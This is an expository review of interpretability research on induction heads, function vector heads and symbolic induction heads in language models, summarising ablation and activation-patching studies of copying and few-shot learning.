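Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, puts the score of a random head at about 0.01. The top heads in eight small models scored between 0.87 and 0.98. Many heads fall between these values, and the cutoff is a matter of convention. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) count heads that score at least about 0.3. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) instead sets the cutoff at the bend in the curve of ranked scores, which can include heads scoring as low as 0.1.

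The induction score also leaves out copying, one of the two behaviors that Olsson and colleagues use to define an induction head. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. On ordinary text, this head attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that produced them, found that a measure based on attention alone was worse at identifying the examples that promote induction.

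If the circuit works as described, an induction head should stop promoting B once A no longer comes before it. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) tests this more directly in models of up to 8 billion parameters by replacing the first A with another token, so that A B … A becomes C B … A. The induction heads kept between −1 and 4 per cent of their contribution to B. Other heads that copy tokens kept 7 to 26 per cent, so some copying doesn't depend on A coming before B.

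### From toy models to large ones

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021, in a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLP blocks. Working mostly from the weights, they multiplied the matrices along the path from the previous-token head to the induction heads' keys and found that, on average, each token matched itself. The matrices that determine what the induction heads copy also tended to raise the score of whichever token the heads attended to. The heads also attended to the right places in a random sequence repeated three times.

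The circuit was slightly bigger than it first appeared, because a software bug had hidden some of the connections. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. So even in a two-layer toy model, some induction heads relied on more than one earlier head.

Olsson and colleagues then asked how much of in-context learning comes from induction heads. They measured in-context learning by token-loss difference, so their results don't show whether these heads drive few-shot accuracy. They studied 34 models and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference appeared to come from induction heads. This is strong causal evidence because attention heads are the only components these models have.

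Ablating induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP blocks, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that these heads were the main cause. In such models, some in-context learning could come from heads and MLP blocks working together, and ablating a head would disrupt that as well.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" had no ablations for its large models, so its evidence for them was mostly about timing. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. The models' predictions also changed in ways consistent with induction. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, they got better at finishing the name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed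 "Mrs" both times before.

These changes are probably related, but induction heads may not be the cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction and many other mechanisms possible. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so they couldn't time the changes precisely.

Researchers have since intervened on larger models, mostly to study literal copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate output module for copying from the context. On random sequences of 128 tokens, the rest of the network had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of that size, and the modified models copied better. A model with another way to copy seems to need fewer induction heads.

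Removing the previous-token heads should also stop induction, and *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that it does. Removing eight or nine of these heads reduced accuracy on repeated random tokens to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and to 0.3 per cent in OLMoE 1B-7B. But the intact models were right only 1 to 5 per cent of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. In OLMoE, removing a matched set of random heads lowered accuracy from 4.8 to 1.3 per cent, which is most of the drop seen when the previous-token heads were removed. These results fit the two-head circuit but add little support for it.

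### Induction in both directions

Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead starts with text in which mask tokens replace some or all of the words, and fills in the masks over several steps using the context on both sides. The standard induction circuit can't work here because it builds its query from the current token, which is now a mask, and all masks look the same.

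Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained attention-only models of both types, with one to three layers, on the same data. The diffusion models with at least two layers got around the problem by using the mask's neighbours. One head in the first layer records the token to the left of each position, and another records the token to the right. They do this at both the mask and the other copy of the missing token, so their output enters both the queries and the keys of the induction heads in the next layer.

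This circuit works about equally well in both directions. In the two-layer diffusion models, repetition raised the log probability of the correct token by 4.13 when the visible copy came earlier in the text and by 4.07 when it came later. Catruna and Radoi analysed the circuit in versions of the models without layer normalisation, where the forward gain was between 3.5 and 3.9. Ablating either of the two neighbour heads reduced this gain by 1.6 to 2.5.

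Another experiment tested the model when the two neighbours pointed to different answers. The model had to fill in "X [mask] Y" after being given "X A Q", which matches on the left, and "J B Y", which matches on the right. It gave A and B nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A.

The diffusion models did better at induction than the left-to-right models only when they could see both sides of the mask. With two layers, the diffusion models scored 4.39 with both sides visible and 2.23 with only the left side visible, while the left-to-right models scored 3.46. This is good causal evidence for a variant of the circuit in small models. Catruna and Radoi leave open whether larger diffusion models with MLP blocks use it too.

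### How much of the copying do induction heads do?

Removing one induction head from a model with many heads and MLP blocks can make surprisingly little difference. Saldaña Ulloa zeroed the output of the top induction head in each of eight small models and measured the effect on a synthetic copying task. For comparison, he did the same to the whole MLP block in the same layer. The table gives the intact model's copying score and how much of it each ablation removed. Negative values mean copying improved.

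| Model | Intact score | Loss without the head | Loss without the MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 12.66 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 small | 12.57 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 medium | 12.63 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| OPT-125M | 12.25 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| OPT-350M | 12.44 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-70M | 11.40 | 1.41 | 2.16 |
| Pythia-160M | 17.68 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 12.36 | 0.09 | −0.27 |

Saldaña Ulloa concludes that the MLP block matters about as much as the top induction head, or more. Removing the block had the larger effect in five of the eight models, but in those five, removing the top induction head was either no worse or not clearly worse than removing a typical random head. In the other three (OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M), removing the top induction head had a clearly larger effect than removing a random head, and a larger effect than removing the MLP block.

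The comparison is also slightly biased against the head, because an MLP block is a much bigger part of the model, and zeroing it could disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to copying. Attention-only models can do induction, so it doesn't require MLP blocks, although a model that has them may come to rely on them.

In most of these models, the copying score kept over 95 per cent of its value after either ablation. This is most likely because other heads can do the same job, and a second experiment on GPT-2 small supports this explanation. Wang measured how much lower the model's loss is on the second copy of a random sequence than on the first, then held the outputs of different sets of heads at their averages. Doing this to all five induction heads reduced the difference by 60.8 per cent, and doing it to a group of thirty heads that included those five reduced it by 94.7 per cent. For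 random sets of thirty heads from the same layers, the median reduction was 1.9 per cent.

In GPT-2 small, removing one induction head has no noticeable effect, removing five does a lot of damage, and removing thirty nearly eliminates copying. Wang selected the thirty heads by how strongly their weights connect them, without looking at their behaviour. Apart from the five, most of these heads do little individually, so tests on single heads would miss them. Thirty heads is about a fifth of the model's attention heads, so this locates induction much less precisely than the two-head circuit suggests.

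### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Outside experiments, models usually copy words and names, which often consist of several tokens, rather than random tokens. Sometimes they have to copy only the meaning, as in translation. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that different heads do these two jobs.

Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to look for heads that copy whole words. The clean prompt contained some random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing" (which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing"), then the same random tokens again and the "w". In the corrupted prompt, other random tokens replaced everything in the first half, so there was no "waxwing" to copy. They patched one head's clean output into the corrupted run at the position just before the final "w", and measured the probability of "ax" one step later. A head that copies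 a single token at a time would raise only the probability of "w". If its output also raises the probability of "ax", the head is probably copying the whole word. To find heads that copy single tokens, they repeated the experiment with random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the next token.

In four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the lists of top token induction heads and top concept induction heads hardly overlapped. Token induction heads attend to the next token, as the standard account predicts, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of the word. A few heads in Llama 2 7B did some of both.

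Feucht and colleagues then replaced the top heads of each kind with their average outputs and tested the models on lists of ten words. In Llama 2 7B, removing the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing the concept heads had the reverse effect. Neither change much harmed the copying of ordinary English words, which the model can do with either kind of head. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

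Without their top 32 token induction heads, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B preserved the gist of a text but could no longer reproduce it token by token. Llama 2 7B paraphrased sentences it should have repeated. It dropped "not without pleasure" from one sentence and turned "in many cases" into "many times". Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a more compact list comprehension.

The information in the concept heads doesn't seem to be specific to any one language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of these heads from a prompt that translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama 2 7B then output the Chinese word for "child". This is more specific evidence than the ablations, because the patch changed which word the model produced without changing the output language.

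Some uses of context involve neither the standard circuit nor any head that scores as an induction head. *Solution or Skeleton?* applies activation patching to three code models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that differ in whether a neighbouring piece of code is finished or only a stub. In each model, only one or two of the 12 heads that carried most of the neighbouring code's effect were induction heads, and the head with the largest effect had an induction score of 0.00. Researchers understand the circuit for repeating a sequence exactly, but a model that picks up the meaning or style of earlier text relies heavily on other heads.

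## Do induction heads explain few-shot learning?

By definition, an induction head promotes a token that is already in the prompt. After "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", the right answer is "late", which does not appear in the prompt. So if induction heads explain how a model learns from examples, they must do more than repeat text.

### The case for induction heads

To explain how induction heads might produce few-shot learning, Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models also have a fuzzy version of induction, which completes A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* is similar to A and B\* to B. In one example, they gave a model with 13 billion parameters lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the label depended on the categories of the two words (0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, 3 for a colour and a fruit). When the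 model had to predict a label, one head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines from the right category. At "January bird", it attended mostly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different label.

On random tokens, the same head scored 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying, so it also counts as an ordinary induction head. The example shows what an induction head can do, but Olsson and colleagues didn't remove the head to test how much the model relies on it.

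Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, looked for a link between induction heads and few-shot learning in OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They used gradients to estimate how important each head was to 14 language tasks, then removed a tenth of the heads at a time, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70 per cent were gone.

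Heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to be important. Removing the least important 20 per cent of heads left much of the model's total prefix-matching score intact, and the total began to fall steeply only after 40 per cent of heads had been removed. Heads that were important when the prompt contained examples also generally had higher scores than heads that were important when it contained none.

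This is only an overlap, because Bansal and colleagues never removed the induction heads specifically. It is also slightly awkward for the theory that accuracy held up for so long. Between 40 and 70 per cent, the model was quickly losing its capacity for prefix matching but did the tasks about as well as before. (The comparison is rough, because they ranked the heads separately for each task when measuring accuracy, but used an average ranking for prefix matching.)

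Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent (1 per cent is about ten heads in Llama) with their average outputs on ordinary text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

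In one task, the model had to tell alternating letters, such as "X H X H", from random letters. In another, it had to sort pairs of words, for instance a fruit and an animal from a piece of furniture and a profession. The labels were meaningless words such as "Foo" and "Bar", so the model could only learn them from the examples. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model and task | Intact model | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without top 3% | Top 3% with induction pattern blocked | Without 3% random heads |
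|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2 20B, letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2 20B, word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

Without those ten heads, Llama's score on the letters fell by more than 30 points, to within 10 points of random guessing. Removing ten randomly chosen heads lowered it by 5.4 points.

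On standard language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy compared with no examples. In Llama, removing the top 1 per cent of induction heads reduced this benefit by 63.8 per cent on a task about whether sentences are subjective, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8 per cent. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads reduced the benefit by 113 per cent, so the examples then lowered accuracy. Hate speech detection was the only task where removing induction heads from Llama wasn't clearly worse than removing random ones.

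For the "blocked" column, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed a token like the current one. This often did about as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2 it usually did more. They conclude that the heads matter because of induction. But in the letter tasks, the blocked tokens were the labels, line breaks and colons. Any head that gathers information from the examples' labels would fail in the same way, whether or not it works by induction, and there is good evidence that models have such heads.

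### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the task itself. They averaged the residual stream of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at the last token of many antonym prompts. They then added the average from layer 12 to the stream at the same layer while the model processed a new word with no examples. GPT-J gave the word's antonym 24.3 per cent of the time, so the average carried some information about the task.

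To find the heads that supply this information, they used a form of denoising:

1. They ran the model on many correct prompts for a task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
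4. They averaged this indirect effect over prompts and tasks, and ranked the heads by it.
5. For each task, they added up the average outputs of the top heads. They call the sum a function vector, or FV.

For a head $a$ and a task $t$, the calculation is

$$\bar{a}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a(p) \qquad\quad \text{effect} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y] \qquad\quad v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

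Here $P_t$ is the set of correct prompts, $a(p)$ is the head's output on prompt $p$, $\tilde{p}$ is a shuffled prompt, $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of top heads, and $v_t$ is the function vector. In the earlier antonym example of denoising, the effect would be 0.38 − 0.10 = 0.28.

Each prompt asks about a different word, so the averaging in step 1 removes most of what is specific to any one word and keeps what the prompts share, which is a layout and a task. The shuffled prompts already have the same layout, so if the average raises the probability of the right answer, it is probably because of the task.

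The heads in $\mathcal{A}$ are now called FV heads. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. In the prompts they looked at, these heads attended mostly to the answers in the few-shot examples.

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors by adding them to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

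| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with FV | No examples | No examples, with FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

They only tested queries that the model gets right with ten proper examples, so the vector alone recovers between 57 and 84 per cent of what the examples achieve (last column). On 34 further tasks, the figure was 46.1 per cent for GPT-J and 74.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B. Results varied a lot by task. In GPT-J, the vector recovered 83.2 per cent for capital cities but only 19.7 per cent for past tenses. The scores with shuffled examples are high even without the vector, partly because a model can sometimes guess the task from wrong answers of the right type.

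Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector only pushes the model towards a group of likely answers, such as the names of capital cities. They first converted the vectors into token probabilities. The vector for capitals favoured "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but the one for antonyms favoured words like "negate" and "wrong", which relate to opposites but aren't likely answers. They then built new vectors that favoured the same top 100 tokens as the originals. For antonyms in GPT-J, accuracy without examples was 48.2 per cent with the original vector and 4.8 per cent with the new one. For capitals it was 83.2 and 58.1 per cent, so a push towards certain answers may explain part of the effect on that task.

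Function vectors also stop working when added in late layers. If they only raised the scores of certain tokens, adding them late should work well. Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow.

Sometimes the vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country in a list, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The result should make the model name the capital of the last country. In GPT-J it did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a vector extracted from examples of that task and 32 per cent for the model given ten examples. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, where the combined vector scored 6 per cent and the model given examples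 scored 45 per cent.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found something similar at about the same time. They saved the whole residual stream at one intermediate layer, at the final arrow of a prompt such as "apple → red, lime → green, plum →", instead of looking for individual heads. They then patched it into a run on "corn →" with no examples. Because the first prompt ended with "plum", the saved vector, which they call a task vector, couldn't contain the answer for "corn". In seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patch kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the few-shot accuracy on 18 simple tasks. Without it, they kept only 10 to 20 per cent.

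This result is much better than the one Todd and colleagues got by adding an average of the whole stream to GPT-J, which scored only 9.5 per cent on their six tasks without examples. Among other differences, Hendel and colleagues replaced the stream instead of adding to it, and they searched for the best layer.

They also gave a model examples of picking the last item in a list, and patched in a task vector for picking the first. The model picked the first item 78 per cent of the time, so the vector can largely override the examples even when the model can still attend to them. How the model builds the vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

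All of these experiments add information to a run that lacks it. They show that a vector from a few heads is often enough to trigger a task, but not that a model with good examples in its prompt needs those heads. Induction heads could still account for most of the model's performance on such a prompt. Settling this required removing both kinds of head from the same models.

### Removing each kind of head

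Yin and Steinhardt did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They used 26 of their 45 tasks to find the FV heads and kept the other 19 for testing. Most of the tasks came from Todd and colleagues. Each prompt had ten examples.

They first checked whether induction heads and FV heads were two different kinds of head. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by FV score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. FV heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. But the two scores are related. In most of the models, a typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high for its FV score.

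Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and the effect approached that of removing FV heads as they removed more heads.

This could mean that induction helps with few-shot learning. It could also be a side effect that arises because the two scores are related, so a long enough list of induction heads will include many FV heads. To separate these explanations, they used "ablation with exclusion". To remove 50 induction heads from Pythia 6.9B, they took the 50 highest-ranked induction heads that were not in the top 2 per cent of FV heads (about 20 of the model's 1,024 heads). They removed FV heads in the same way, skipping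 the top induction heads.

Removing induction heads while keeping the top FV heads hardly affected few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, the effect was about as small as that of removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects widened as the models got larger. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, or with the outputs of other heads, gave similar results.

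This is strong evidence that few-shot learning in these models depends more on FV heads than on induction heads. But the comparison isn't completely even, because Yin and Steinhardt chose the FV heads for their effect on few-shot answers and the induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. It isn't surprising, then, that the FV heads matter more to few-shot answers, even on new tasks. Ranking the induction heads by their causal effect on copying would make the comparison fairer.

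Exclusion also leaves the top FV heads in place, including any that do induction as well, so it doesn't measure what induction contributes through those heads.

### Why did earlier studies point to induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons. They consider the most important to be that Olsson and colleagues measured token-loss difference rather than few-shot accuracy. In the models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did, although this gap shrank as the models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. This is surprising because Olsson and colleagues got their strongest ablation results from small models, but those models had no MLP blocks, so both findings could be right.

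The second reason is the relation between the two scores. Bansal et al. and Crosbie and Shutova did study performance on tasks, but they didn't account for the possibility that some of their induction heads also functioned as FV heads.

The third is model size. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy, so a study of small models could easily have concluded that induction heads were crucial. Model size can't explain the results from Llama 3 8B, InternLM2 20B or OPT-66B, which are all larger than any model Yin and Steinhardt tested.

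The remaining explanation for why removing ten heads damaged Llama 3 8B so much is the relation between induction scores and FV scores, but this may not be enough. In seven models, the top 1 per cent of induction heads includes no top FV heads. If Llama 3 8B is like those models, excluding top FV heads would have spared none of the ten heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed, and the damage would have been the same. The ten heads could still have fairly high FV scores, but neither team measured FV scores in that model.

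Differences between the tasks may be part of the answer. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the right answer was always one of the labels in the examples, so a head that finds a similar example and copies its label could solve the task. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translation, the examples don't contain the answer. Induction heads may well be important for the first kind of prompt and not for the second. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this idea some support. It describes models that learn to predict synthetic sequences of tokens from earlier parts of the same sequence. When all induction heads were zeroed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing random heads made little difference. But this experiment didn't exclude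 FV heads from the ablation either, so it doesn't settle the question. Ablation with exclusion on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks would be a better test.

### From induction heads to FV heads

Induction heads could also help few-shot learning develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt measured both scores at eight points in the training of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores soon levelled off or fell slightly. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training.

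Many heads that became strong FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no FV heads become induction heads.

They offer two conjectures to explain this. The first is that a model learns the simpler induction mechanism early, and some induction heads then develop into FV heads, which are better at few-shot learning. This fits with the small effect of removing induction heads from a fully trained model. It also fits with the timing, since few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before there were any strong FV heads. But it doesn't explain where some FV heads came from, because their induction scores were low throughout training.

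The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because they divide their attention between the two, even though they still do induction. If so, FV heads that show little induction should matter less. But removing FV heads outside the top induction heads did considerable damage, so Yin and Steinhardt find this conjecture harder to defend.

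No one has directly tested either conjecture. Yin and Steinhardt suggest suppressing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop. If they did, that would suggest that FV heads don't need induction heads to form, even though induction heads appear first.

### Models that reuse their layers

How much a model relies on induction heads also seems to depend on its training. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues compared three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The baseline had 36 separate layers from the start. The grown model began with four layers. At intervals during training, they copied its middle four layers and inserted the copies, which then trained independently, until the model had 36. The looped model had 28 layers, eight of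 which ran twice, so its input also went through 36 steps.

Copying layers also copies the induction heads in them. Kapl and colleagues took the 12 heads with the highest induction scores in the finished grown model and traced them back to the original four layers. Ten of the 12 descended from two heads, both of which already had high induction scores before the first copying.

The grown and looped models both had a larger token-loss difference than the baseline, and both did better on school maths problems. With eight examples in the prompt, the grown model's lead over the baseline widened to about 7 percentage points, but the looped model's lead nearly disappeared.

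Kapl and colleagues then repeated the ablations with exclusion. When they removed a larger share of the induction heads, few-shot performance and token-loss difference both fell further in the grown and looped models than in the baseline. So the grown and looped models rely more on induction heads, but in all three models, removing FV heads still hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

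They also measured how much each ablation raised the loss at different positions in a text. With 9 per cent of the heads removed, ablating FV heads already raised the loss substantially early in the text, and the increase then mostly levelled off. The increase from ablating induction heads kept growing later in the text. It eventually exceeded the increase from ablating FV heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the baseline.

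Token-loss difference favours induction heads partly because any damage that is equally large early and late in a text cancels out. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.40. If removing some FV heads adds 0.30 to both, the difference is still 0.40, and the heads appear irrelevant. If removing some induction heads adds 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.15 at the 500th, the difference falls to 0.30. These numbers are invented, but the baseline model shows the same pattern. Removing its induction heads reduced token-loss difference more, even though removing its FV heads did more damage to its predictions late in the text.

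## Which heads infer an abstract rule from examples?

A model that continues "hot → cold, tall → short, early →" with "late" learned these opposites in training, so its FV heads may only need to signal which stored association to use. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a task where stored associations don't help. A typical prompt has two examples and an unfinished third, each on its own line: "cup ^ road ^ cup", "leaf ^ nine ^ leaf", "salt ^ drum ^". The answer is "salt", because the third word always repeats the first, which is called the ABA rule. Under the other rule, ABB, the third word repeats the second, so the examples would end in "road" and "nine" and the answer would be "drum".

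The words here are invented, but Yang and colleagues also picked tokens at random and never used the same token in two examples, so the model can only find the rule by comparing the tokens within each example. Psychologists have used patterns like these with seven-month-old babies to argue that human thought involves symbols.

Literal induction isn't enough to solve these prompts either. An ordinary induction head at the last "^" promotes tokens that followed "^" earlier in the prompt. That includes "drum" but not "salt", so the head would favour "drum" under both rules. Yet Llama 3.1 70B gets 95 per cent of the prompts right with two examples.

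### The three stages

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three steps, each carried out by a different type of attention head:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the third token of each example. At the second "cup", such a head attends to the first "cup", but copies that token's position in the example rather than its identity. The residual stream now records that this token matches the first item, which Yang and colleagues treat as an abstract variable, A. In an ABB example, it would record B.
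2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the final "^". They attend to the third token of each example, read the variable stored there, and predict that the next token will be another A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, also work at the final "^". They find the token that plays the part of A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "salt".

### Separating variables from tokens

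To find these heads, an experimenter has to distinguish a head that carries the variable A from one that carries the word "salt". Simply changing the examples from ABA to ABB would change the variable and the answer together. Yang and colleagues therefore used two kinds of prompt pair, and patched activations from the second prompt of each pair into the first:

| Pair | First prompt | Second prompt | Predicted answer after patching |
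|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | cup road cup, leaf nine leaf, salt drum → **salt** | road cup cup, nine leaf leaf, drum salt → **salt** | drum |
| Token | cup road cup, leaf nine leaf, salt drum → **salt** | cup road cup, leaf nine leaf, drum salt → **drum** | drum |

In the abstract pair, the rule changes but the answer doesn't. If a head carries the variable, patching it should make the model apply ABB to "salt drum" and answer "drum". That answer is wrong for both original prompts, so a head can't produce it by carrying over the second prompt's answer. In the token pair, only the answer changes, so patching should change the model's answer at heads that carry the word itself.

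The score for a head is how far the patch moves the logits towards the predicted answer. With $c$ as the first prompt, $c^*$ as the same prompt with the patch, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ as the logit of token $y$, it is

$$s = \big(f(c^*)[\text{drum}] - f(c^*)[\text{salt}]\big) - \big(f(c)[\text{drum}] - f(c)[\text{salt}]\big)$$

If "salt" leads by 5.0 before the patch and by 4.4 after it, the head scores 0.6. Yang and colleagues kept only heads whose scores passed a significance test with less than a 5 per cent chance that even one head in the model would pass by luck.

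In Llama 3.1 70B, the results matched the proposed order. Patching with abstract pairs identified heads in early layers at the third token of each example, and heads in middle layers at the final "^". Patching with token pairs at the final "^" identified heads in later layers. The heads also mostly attended to the proposed positions. For example, the retrieval heads attended to the first item of the unfinished example under ABA and to the second under ABB.

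Yang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell the two rules apart from the heads' outputs, and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6 per cent of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 per cent for symbolic induction heads, so part of their output represents the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are. The outputs also contain some information about the specific tokens. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably implements the three steps only approximately.

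Symbolic induction heads seem to look up what belongs in the third slot of an example, rather than what comes after a B. Yang and colleagues tested this with longer rules, such as AABA and ABCB, and found that the heads' queries and keys fitted the token's position within its example better than they fitted the previous variable. The name "symbolic induction head" is therefore slightly misleading, because it might suggest that these heads match on the previous variable, just as ordinary induction heads match on the previous token.

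### Are these heads necessary, and are they new?

For the ablations, Yang and colleagues ranked the heads of each type by score and removed more and more of them, starting from the top. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same effect.

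They conclude that all three types are both necessary and sufficient for the task. The ablations support necessity, but by "sufficient" they mean only that patching the heads changes the answer in a predictable way. This is weaker than showing that the circuit works with the rest of the model neutralised. They also don't report how the ablations affected other tasks, and removing a universal head like L1H29 would probably ruin this task too. The patching results partly guard against mistaking such a head for one specific to this task, because a head that does the same thing in both prompts of a pair gets a score near zero.

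Symbolic induction heads appear to differ from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads in Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the symbolic induction score and the prefix-matching score was only 0.11. Yang and colleagues describe the two sets of heads as disjoint, although a low correlation over thousands of heads doesn't rule out a few that do both jobs.

The correlation with FV scores was much higher, at 0.86, and they suggest that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same. But they calculated the FV scores on the ABA and ABB prompts, so both scores measure how much information a head's output at the final "^" gives the model about the same two rules. This makes the correlation less impressive. It would be more surprising if the heads that supply function vectors for translation or capital cities were also the symbolic induction heads.

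When FV scores were calculated at the third token of each example instead, they correlated with the scores for symbol abstraction heads (0.47) but not with those for symbolic induction heads (0.06). This suggests that the model first represents the rule separately for each example, and that the symbolic induction heads then combine these representations.

### What do more examples change?

Llama 3.1 70B is good at this task with two examples, but smaller models need more. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on ABA is 17 per cent with one example and 99 per cent with ten. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tests whether the extra examples bring in new heads or strengthen the signal from the same ones, by repeating the patching experiments in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B.

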